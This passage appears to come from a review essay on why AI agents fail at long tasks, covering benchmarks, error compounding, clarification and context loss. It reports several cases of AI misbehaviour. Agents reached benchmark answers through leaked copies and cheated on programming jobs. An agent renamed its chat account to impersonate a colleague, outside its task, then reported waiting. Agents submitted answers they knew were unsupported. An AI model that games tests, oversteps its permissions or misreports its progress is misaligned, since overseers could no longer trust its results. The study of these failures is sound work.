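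They tested agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 14 in the February preprint and 15 in the final version. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline half of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, each question has a single checkable answer. They used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Dropping those tasks raised the agents' accuracy considerably, so some apparent agent failures were due to errors in the tasks.

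Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, made a fifth of the tool calls fail, or changed the data format. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Runs still differed because of technical factors such as how a busy server groups its calculations.

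The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The team reports safety separately, since an agent that causes a disaster in one run out of a hundred should not get a good score just because the other 99 went well.

Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy on both benchmarks. In *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, Kahn (2026) reports that reliability improved one-seventh as fast as accuracy on the customer service benchmark and half as fast on the other. He has probably swapped the two figures, because Rabanser and colleagues describe moderate gains on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, and barely any on GAIA.

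Newer models show the same pattern. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3 percent accuracy and an overall reliability of 0.81, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5 percent and 0.89. Most of the gain in reliability came from better predictability, and the consistency of outcomes rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Princeton ran GPT-5.2 at several reasoning settings, and if the lower figures come from the run without reasoning, less of the improvement is due to the newer model. On GAIA, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

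Newer agents do fail much less often than older ones, which is what higher accuracy means. But Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise them, and they describe reliability as a matter of how agents fail, not how often. The score also rises slowly because of what it includes. One-ninth of the total depends on whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, another ninth on whether they take the same actions in the same order, and another on whether they use similar amounts of money and time. Most models already cope with tool faults almost perfectly, so that part of the score can hardly rise. An engineer who cares only whether the invoices are right would weight these parts differently, as the team recommends.

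The preprint's measure of outcome consistency also contained a mistake, which four readers reported. If *s* is the share of runs that succeed, the corrected score for a task is

(2*s* − 1)².

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The original formula gave zero to any task on which the five results differed, so the overall score was the share of tasks with five matching results, which is arguably easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5, the most consistent model in Kahn's account of the preprint, scored 73 percent, so its results varied on about a quarter of the tasks it attempted five times under the same conditions.

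An agent that fails consistently also gets a high consistency score. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker succeeds 17 percent of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others. The team later discovered that a missing component in its agent software had made every GAIA task with a spreadsheet fail. It also closed three ways agents could reach the answers, including online copies of the benchmark. Both problems distorted the comparison of accuracy with reliability, though the overall trend remained after the fixes.

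Discrimination is the most discouraging metric for an engineer who wants to use an agent's confidence to decide which tasks she can safely leave to it. It measures how often the agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50 percent. The 15 agents on the tracker score between 54 and 75 percent, and the most accurate agent has the lowest score. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they have become no better at identifying which tasks they will get wrong. Reviewing only the work that the agent is unsure about would therefore miss many of its failures.

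The results on rewording fit neither explanation exactly. GPT-4o was told to rewrite the instructions as a hurried user would, with typos and abbreviations, while keeping all the information. Most recent models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools leave few ways to act on a request, so a slight misreading matters little, while on the open web it can lead the agent to run a different search. Unless GPT-4o dropped a detail, the agents had the same information and interpreted it differently, which is closer to misjudged scope than to a slip in execution.

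### Do long tasks fail faster than expected?

Neither benchmark systematically varies task length. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) does, using 396 tasks split equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks fall into four groups by how long a person would need, which was mostly estimated. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted each task three times with a simple tool loop and three times with a loop that included a notepad, for a total of 23,392 runs.

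Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than a constant risk of failure per step would predict. They assume that a medium task is twice as long as a short one and a long task four times as long, so they predict a model's success rate on medium tasks by squaring its rate on short tasks, and on long tasks by raising that rate to the fourth power. In their two examples, Qwen3 30B completed 22 percent of long tasks against a predicted 33 percent, and Mistral Nemo completed 12 percent of medium tasks against a predicted 29 percent.

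The full results don't. The table averages the same calculation across all ten models, treating very long tasks as eight times as long as short ones.

| Human time | Average success | Constant-risk prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | (starting point) |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 62% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50% | 46% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52% | 29% |

Success drops slightly faster than predicted at first, then levels off. Eight of the ten models do better than predicted on long tasks, and all ten do on very long tasks. The multipliers also favor the claim, because the long tasks take humans at least six times as long as the short ones. The results are therefore consistent with METR's data, in which the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer.

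It doesn't settle why the hazard falls. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. A task that takes a person longer may therefore need few extra steps from the agent. With partial credit for completed subtasks, the average score in document processing fell only from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest, while in software it fell from 0.90 to 0.44. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

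Khanal and colleagues blame correlated errors for the decay they report. An agent that has gone wrong once tends to stay wrong, they argue, and their appendix derives a lower chance of success for correlated errors than for independent ones. The derivation has the sign backwards. For two steps that each fail with probability *ε*,

probability that both succeed = (1 − *ε*)² + covariance of the failures.

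If failures at two steps are positively correlated, their covariance is positive, which raises the probability that both steps succeed. The errors fall in fewer runs, so more runs have none. Suppose each step fails 10 percent of the time. Both steps succeed 81 percent of the time if the failures are independent, and 90 percent of the time if they always occur together. Over ten steps, the figures are 35 and 90 percent.

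An error does harm when it makes later errors more frequent. Suppose an agent makes an error at 2 percent of steps and corrects 90 percent of its errors. It completes a 100-step task 82 percent of the time. If its first error, even a corrected one, raises the error rate to 10 percent for the rest of the task, its success rate falls to 55 percent. At 200 steps, its success rate is 23 percent. A constant risk per step that gave 55 percent at 100 steps would give 31 percent at 200. The agent does worse than that because its overall error rate rises with task length.

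Khanal and colleagues report two signs that agents may deteriorate over long runs. First, agents more often fail before finishing the first subtask when the task is longer. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1 percent on short tasks to 25 percent on very long ones. But an agent that fails this early has had little time to accumulate errors, and the task may just have been hard from the start. Second, a "meltdown" detector fired most often for two of the best models, in 19 and 13 percent of their very long runs. The detector measures how varied the agent's last five tool calls are, and at the threshold used, it fires when they include at least four different tools. It could therefore fire on an agent that is making good progress, and it would miss one that is stuck repeating a single command.

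### Errors that breed errors

A better test needs control over the errors themselves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) got this control by reducing long tasks to execution alone. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each round they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The model didn't need to make a plan or have outside knowledge, and each addition was trivial.

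Nearly all the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models tested on this task got the first round right almost every time. Within 15 rounds, even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had a less than even chance of still having the correct total. The larger models stayed accurate for longer than the smaller ones, although both started out near perfect, because a small difference in per-step reliability has a larger effect over many rounds.

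The accuracy of single rounds fell as well. Sinha and colleagues counted a round as correct if the model added properly to whatever total it had before, so an early mistake didn't count against every later round. If per-step reliability had been constant, this figure would have stayed level. They considered two possible causes: the growing length of the text, since models often get less accurate with long inputs, and the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it.

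To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers had the model continue from a record of earlier rounds in which they had made a chosen share of its answers wrong. With the length held constant, the model made more errors when its history contained more errors. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, remained in much larger models that handled a long but error-free history well. This is plausibly because language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

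The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before answering each round. Their accuracy late in the task stayed about the same however many errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training models to get answers right weakens their tendency to produce a likely continuation, and that a model that reasons afresh each time relies less on what it wrote before. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single answer. Without it, even very large models managed only a few additions. GPT-5 with reasoning managed more than 1,000, and the next best, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432.

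Most agents now reason before they act, so the strongest form of self-conditioning may matter less than it did in 2025. That would fit a hazard rate that falls with length, which is hard to reconcile with errors always causing more errors. However, adding up numbers is a narrow test, because a false total doesn't change what the next addition should be. An agent that misdiagnoses the double charge at step 10 may take 50 correct steps towards the wrong repair, and careful reasoning at each of those steps won't necessarily reveal the early error.

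### Buying reliability with votes

If long histories cause trouble, the agent could keep better notes or divide the work into short pieces. Khanal and colleagues tested the first idea with their notepad, which fed the agent's own notes back to it at every step. The notepad did not improve any of the ten models' partial-credit scores on longer tasks. Six models' scores changed by 0.03 or less, and Kimi K2.5 had the largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.71.

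They recommend splitting a long task into independent short ones, and estimate that it would then succeed about as often as a single short task. They overlook that every piece has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 completed 93 percent of short tasks, so it would complete four in a row only 75 percent of the time, less than the 85 percent it achieved on undivided long tasks. Splitting a task helps if something catches the errors in one piece before the next begins.

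*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the paper's 20-disk puzzle takes at least 1,048,575.

They divided the task into single moves, with one call to the model for each. Each call contains only the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. Because each call starts with a clean context window, the model never sees its earlier mistakes, which could otherwise lead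 it to make more.

Then the calls vote. The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by a margin of *m* votes. If each call is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and there is one rival answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*m*).

The team mostly used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without reasoning, which got about 0.22 percent of moves wrong. With a single call per move, it would make roughly 2,300 errors over the whole puzzle. A margin of two votes would reduce that to about five, and a margin of three to about 0.01 on average, or a 99 percent chance of no errors. The team used a margin of three, and the system made every move correctly. It also discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, on the theory that they probably came from faulty reasoning.

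The estimated cost was about $3,500, or roughly a tenth of a cent per call at a little over three calls per move. The required voting margin grows slowly as tasks get longer, because each extra vote in the margin cuts errors by a factor of about 450. A puzzle 450 times as long would need a margin of four. But this depends heavily on the accuracy of a single call. If the model were right only 60 percent of the time, the same reliability would require a margin of 46 votes and about 230 calls per move. If it were right less than 50 percent of the time, with one rival answer, voting would increase errors.

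The votes on each step also have to be independent. If they are correlated, they can all contain the same mistake, and voting can't correct it. Asking GPT-5 again, for example, would not have helped with the METR tasks that it failed every time. Correlation between errors on different steps, however, increases the number of runs with no errors.

Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. A few lines describe the whole state of the puzzle, so a model call doesn't need to remember previous moves. The procedure for solving it is already known, and each step has exactly one right answer, short enough for software to compare. A single wrong vote doesn't change the puzzle, because the system counts the votes before it makes a move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution and left the harder problem of finding a plan to future work.

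The billing task has few of these properties. The agent discovers its steps as it goes, and what it should do at step 14 may depend on something it read at step 3. Two correct repairs to the code may not share a single line, so software can't count them as votes for the same answer, although it could run the same tests on both. Some of the work does divide neatly, such as calculating each customer's refund, and taking three votes per customer might be worth the extra computation there. But more votes wouldn't help decide whether to alter last month's invoices or issue credit notes, because every call would lack the same rule.

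## Experiments that change what the agent knows about its task

Conversely, a researcher can keep the task and the model the same and change what the agent knows. If the agent fails when given half of the requirements and succeeds when given all of them, it failed the first time because it lacked information. Ordinary slips can't explain the difference, because the model was about as prone to them both times.

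### Taking requirements away

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests agents in a setting close to a real commission. Its 100 tasks are built from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent starts with an incomplete request for new software, and a second model, which has the full requirements, plays the client. The agent can ask the client any number of questions, then writes the software without further help. It succeeds only if the program passes every test.

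For two smaller models, the team also ran the tasks under two other conditions, one with no client to ask and one with the complete requirements provided at the start. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 percent of the tasks without a client, 49 percent after asking questions, and 75 percent with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5, 39 and 71 percent. Asking questions closed 62 percent of the gap between having no client and having the complete requirements for Luna, and 52 percent for GLM.

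The lowest scores overstate the harm of ordinary vagueness, because the tests need to start the program in a particular way and read its output in a particular format, and an agent can hardly guess those details. The more informative comparison is between the 51 tasks Luna failed after asking questions and the 25 it failed with complete requirements. Roughly half of its failures after asking came from requirements it hadn't obtained or understood, and the other half from building the software wrongly even when it had everything it needed. The split for GLM-5.3 Flash is about the same. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two explanations.

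Seven stronger models were tested only in the condition where they could question a client. GPT-6 Astra completed 67 percent of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 60 percent. These models are only a release or so behind the newest, but they weren't tested in the other two conditions, so nobody can divide up their failures in the same way.

Suggestive evidence comes from a separate quiz in which each agent, in another run from the same conversation, answered about five questions per task on what the client wanted. Where the agent's answer was correct, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model. If failures were independent, an agent that understood all five requirements of a task would still succeed only 48 to 63 percent of the time, which is close to the scores most of the models achieved. Misunderstood requirements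 were more likely to fail, with the code passing only 34 to 68 percent of the time, but wrong answers were less common.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on professional tasks from many occupations. In one variant, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work lower on these prompts, and the model struggled most with working out the missing context. GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and the result doesn't show how a professional would have done with the same prompts.

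In both experiments, researchers chose what to leave out, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often real instructions omit something vital.

### Do agents know when to ask?

Coding agents benefit from asking questions when they are required to ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source projects and had GPT-4o remove much of the detail. A simulated user had the full text. When instructions required agents to consult this user, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 89 percent as many issues as it did when given the full text at the start. Older Claude models reached up to 80 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent.

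These figures aren't comparable with the 62 and 52 percent from the Upwork tasks, because they give success as a share of success with full information, and an agent that never asks anything already resolves some issues. The simulated user could also reveal which files needed changing, though Sonnet 4 obtained that information on only 12 percent of issues.

The agents seldom asked questions unless they were required to. Even when the researchers encouraged questions, most models struggled to tell vague issues from complete ones. Of the models tested, all of which are now old, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89 and 84 percent.

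In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement on models from early 2026. They took 300 programming and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each. The gaps were missing values, ambiguous wording or contradictions. One request, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those about the gaps. The team kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking.

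The table gives the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts and the share of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Tasks | Everything provided | Able to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% |
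| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67% | 2% | 24% |

The agents had the skill to do most of these tasks and a way to get the missing details, but they rarely got every detail. Missed questions compound as errors do. If an agent has a 61 percent chance of finding each gap, independent of the others, it has only a 14 percent chance of finding all the gaps in a task with four. Longer tasks usually contain more gaps, so success can fall with length even when the agent makes no other mistakes.

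Newer models may explain part of why questions recovered so much more in the Upwork tasks, but the set-up also made asking easier. The instructions told agents to clarify the critical details before starting, and the client answered broad questions. In HiL-Bench, the agent had to notice each gap by itself, usually partway through the work. When Trinh and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 the task description but not the database, it asked about 11 percent of the gaps instead of 61 percent. A billing agent might likewise have no reason to ask about credit notes until it saw how the company had corrected earlier invoices.

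Opus 4.6 often noticed a gap and wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models seldom noticed the gap and mostly carried on confidently with a wrong assumption, as Karpathy had complained.

Training seems able to reduce this weakness. Trinh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each relevant question, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks it hadn't seen before. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. Newer models may well ask better questions than those in the table.

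Real people are harder to consult than simulated ones, who always know the answer and reply at once. In the real Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 69 percent of the requirements missing from the client's first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation. Clients revealed the rest later. They presumably hadn't thought of some of these requirements at the start, so an agent couldn't have learned them by asking then.

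### The same information in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) changed when the model received information, but eventually provided all of it. They split 600 complete instructions into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. Later messages added that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

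"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores were 39 percent lower on average when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. When they got all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list, they kept 95 percent of their original score, so the new wording wasn't the main problem. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to lower scores.

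The models tended to answer too early and filled in missing details with assumptions. They later relied on their first attempt even when new information contradicted it. A final message that repeated everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored with the original instructions.

Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times per condition, which let them separate a model's best-case performance from its variation. If *S* is the set of ten scores, from 0 to 100, then

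aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*,

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*.

In the piecemeal conversations, aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent. For the same instruction, a model's good runs scored about 50 points higher than its bad ones.

So a change in context can look like unreliability. Suppose the engineer tries ten times to explain the billing problem over five messages, and gets six good repairs and four bad ones. The agent would seem erratic to her, and it would be inconsistent by any measure. But the same agent might succeed nearly every time if she put everything into one message. The simulated customers in τ-bench also explain what they want over a conversation, so this may cause some of the inconsistency that researchers measured there.

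However, the two percentages exaggerate how neatly the loss divides between aptitude and unreliability. Four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, scored 0 or 100. On the usual way of calculating percentiles, any instruction with between two and eight successes in ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a model that drops from ten successes to three loses no aptitude. The split does show that piecemeal instructions seldom make a task impossible for a model, but not that the average score stays the same while results vary more.

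Randomness in word choice isn't the main cause either. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 18 points to 3. In piecemeal conversations, about 30 points remained even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

The newest models in that study date from the first half of 2025. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in September with some later models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and GPT-4o lost 0.193. The loss has shrunk but not disappeared, at least in models of this size. The team ran each conversation only once, at zero temperature, so their results can't show whether variation still accounts for most of the loss.

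They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies were causing its mistakes. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. On the pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those results would have changed on any rerun. The average score over all tasks rose by only 0.027. Replacing the replies helped a lot when the task was to choose software commands and hurt when it was to write code, probably because earlier drafts of a program are useful. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long sums, where a model's past mistakes led to new ones.

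*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also reports the drop outside these six kinds of task, on questions whose answers combine several facts, whether or not the model can search documents for those facts.

In all these conversations, a simulated user reveals one fact at a time and doesn't object to wrong guesses, whereas a real user often would. The tasks are also short and mostly done in chat. An agent that works for an hour has more chances to reread the instructions, but also more time to build on a wrong guess.

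### Losing the place in a long input

An agent may have every fact it needs and still use the wrong one. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested models on long lists of small, easy jobs, such as adding numbers, sorting short lists of codes or rearranging a table. The model had to do all the jobs in order, in one continuous answer. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 90.9 percent of the items right when input and output together came to 4,000 tokens (pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word), but 55.4 percent at 128,000 tokens. It completed 41 of 240 documents of that longer length without a mistake.

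In the sorting job, the models still knew how to sort and kept doing it, but they sorted the wrong codes. Each input line holds a few codes, and the model's corresponding output line counts as correct only if it lists exactly those codes in order. The researchers also checked whether each output line was in order, whatever codes it contained, and far more lines passed this check than were correct.

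In that version of the job, the lines had no numbers, so a model that skipped one line got every later line wrong, and a single skip could account for hundreds of errors. Removing the numbers from otherwise identical lists cut accuracy on the sorting job by 64 percent for the longest lists. Numbering the lines is a simple change to the format that prevents many of these failures.

It isn't clear which explanation the result favours, because the design can't separate the effect of a longer text from that of more steps. The result counts as a failure of context handling, but about half of the 128,000 tokens are the model's own output, so a longer document also means more steps.

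Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of long text from the effect of many steps. Nine models performed up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances, with one instruction per message. The models saw either the whole history or a shortened history with a record of the current state. Success fell faster with the number of steps when the history was shortened, so Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the failures. But a shortened history also contains less information, including the model's own earlier reasoning, so the steeper fall could just as well be a context failure caused by the shortening.

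*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) provides evidence that length does harm by itself. With a longer input, the small model Llama 3.1 8B lost more than half of its accuracy at adding up variables, although its score for retrieving the relevant facts fell by only 8 percent, so finding a fact and using it are evidently separate abilities. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), cites tests in which web agents succeeded 40 to 50 percent of the time on a short task, but less than 10 percent of the time when the same task came inside a longer history. The agents failed mostly because they forgot the goal and got stuck in loops.

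These experiments used weaker models than companies now deploy. Mittal's included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Willette and colleagues used fairly recent models, but only ones that anyone can download, and they turned reasoning off. They left out the leading commercial models because those models often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Also, an agent with tools would sort the codes with a ten-line script, so it would not need to keep track of its place.

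*EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, one with a context window of 200,000 tokens and the other with a million. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours of work and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though both versions could keep notes and files outside the window. This suggests that long inputs help the best models more than they hurt them.

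### When a summary replaces the history

A long enough task will fill even a million-token context window. If the full history is then replaced with a summary, which is called compaction, the agent can lose context it once had.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent could still finish a task after its history was compressed, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and one of twelve models compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the compressed history. It finished 56.7 percent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 percent with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models.

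The harm depended on where the agent's progress was stored. On web research, where the findings exist only in the history, success fell from 53 percent after an early interruption to 35 percent after a late one. On programming tasks, success rose from 64 to 86 percent, because by the later interruption much of the work was already in the code. An agent with no summary still finished 72 percent of the programming tasks when resuming from the latest interruption point.

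Some bad summaries left out work already done, so the agent repeated it until it ran out of steps. Others presented a tentative finding as settled, so the agent stopped too soon.

This was a severe test. It cut the programming histories to a tenth of their length, although they averaged fewer than 9,000 tokens and no current agent would need to compress them at all. The agent also had to finish in the number of steps the original run had left. Even with its full history, a run might sometimes have needed more steps, so the summaries may not account for all of the loss.

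*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under more realistic conditions. The agents worked for hours on jobs such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program, and summarised their context after 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same however often they summarised. But on the research papers, the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it summarised most often.

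The summaries also lost rules, which the scores did not show. The instructions for rebuilding a program included three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three and the tenth omitted about two, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked the model to keep the user's constraints. Each summary drew on the one before, so lost rules did not return. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 of the three rules, compared with 0.5 for Opus 4.6.

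Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. The agent can work out what it is building by reading the files, but it can't learn from them what the user has forbidden.

Losing an instruction about what to leave alone, such as "Never alter an invoice that has gone out", matters more for autonomy than a few points on a benchmark. An agent that lost this instruction would still repair a double charge and pass every test of the repair, so a company that looked only at test results would think the agent was ready to work alone.

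The study doesn't show that agents broke the rules they had lost. When agents cheated on the programming jobs, they had started before the first summary. The models were also at least six months old when the study was published, and Opus 4.6's better record suggests that careful summaries are possible. A simpler remedy is to repeat the user's instructions word for word instead of summarizing them.

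### Rules that appear only in the prompt

A company could also give its agent a billing handbook with rules that weren't in its training data. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can use such new material, with 1,899 tasks for which experts wrote material that models can't already know. Some tasks require the model to apply an unfamiliar system of rules, and others to follow a new procedure or work out a pattern from data. The material averages about 10,000 tokens. To confirm that it was necessary, *CL-bench* also tested GPT-5.1, then the best model on the benchmark, without it, and the model solved only 0.9 percent of 1,000 tasks.

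*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 percent of the requirements it examined to the task or its material, most of them to an explicit statement, so models that fail this test mostly fail to use information they already have. Twelve existing methods for helping models use such material brought only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. *CLBench-V* (2026), which adds charts, maps and scanned pages, has separate levels for finding a fact, applying it, and learning a new body of knowledge, so it can help identify which of these abilities is weak.

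GPT-5.1 is about a year old. SWE-Clar provides a rough check on newer models, though it gives them plain answers from a client instead of a new system of rules. Li and colleagues found that the nine models still described a requirement wrongly 3 to 6 percent of the time after the client had fully explained it. If a task has five such requirements and the errors are independent, a 5 percent error rate leaves at least one misunderstanding in nearly one task in four.

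These tests cover only part of what a new employee learns. They give the model complete written material, whereas the learning Patel had in mind comes from months of seeing how other people react to the work. A model with a perfect score on CL-bench could apply the credit-note rule once someone added it to the handbook, but it would not have discovered the rule by itself.

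## What goes wrong: transcript studies and incident reports

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what information the agent would have. Nobody controls that in ordinary work, so people have to infer why an agent failed from its transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and everything its tools returned.

Transcripts can be hard to interpret because one failure may have several plausible causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was kept, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the rest of the run reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. A researcher who had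 to pick one cause could defend any of three. Sending the question to the wrong person looks like a slip. Renaming an account was outside the task's scope. The chat had also shown the agent what it had done, so it failed to use information in its context window.

### How a failure gets its label

In most studies of this kind, researchers collect transcripts of failed runs, read some, and define the kinds of failure they find. Two or more people then label the same transcripts separately. If their labels match well enough, a language model labels the rest, since few teams can afford to have people read thousands of long transcripts.

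The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two people would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two people give the same label to 80 percent of transcripts, and chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, kappa is 0.6. A high kappa shows that people apply the definitions in the same way, but the definitions may still describe symptoms of failures rather than their causes.

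In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems in which agents with roles such as manager, programmer and tester exchange messages. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Agreement on the labels, measured by kappa, was 0.88 between people and 0.77 for the model that took over the labelling. Over 1,642 transcripts, 44.2 percent of the failures concerned system design and how agents followed their instructions, 32.3 percent communication between agents, and 23.5 percent checking the result.

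Later studies reuse these categories. Most of the communication group is made up of failures that a lone agent can also have, such as drifting off the task or acting against its own reasoning. The mix of failures changes with the task, so shares from one set of tasks are a poor guide to another. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which covers 3,211 failed runs, mishandled edge cases appeared in 27.9 percent of failures on one coding dataset, against a baseline of 3.0 percent.

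### Longer tasks, one agent

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON by lengthening tasks. It covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated robot with two arms. For the first two settings, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always completed, then added intermediate steps or joined several tasks together. One combined task was to find out what customers thought of a brush and how much the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order had cost.

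Agents failed 1,995 of 3,132 runs. With the robot, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 percent on the shortest tasks to 7 percent on the longest. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. It classed more than half as planning errors, meaning the agent broke the task into the wrong steps, put them in the wrong order, or chose the wrong action.

Planning errors made up 37 percent of failures on operating-system tasks, 75 percent on websites, 79 percent on databases and 95 percent with the robot. The robot figure was almost inevitable, because the agent had to write its whole plan in advance and never saw how the early moves turned out. Failures on operating-system tasks were the most varied, with instruction errors making up 26 percent, problems with the environment 17 percent and memory limits 15 percent.

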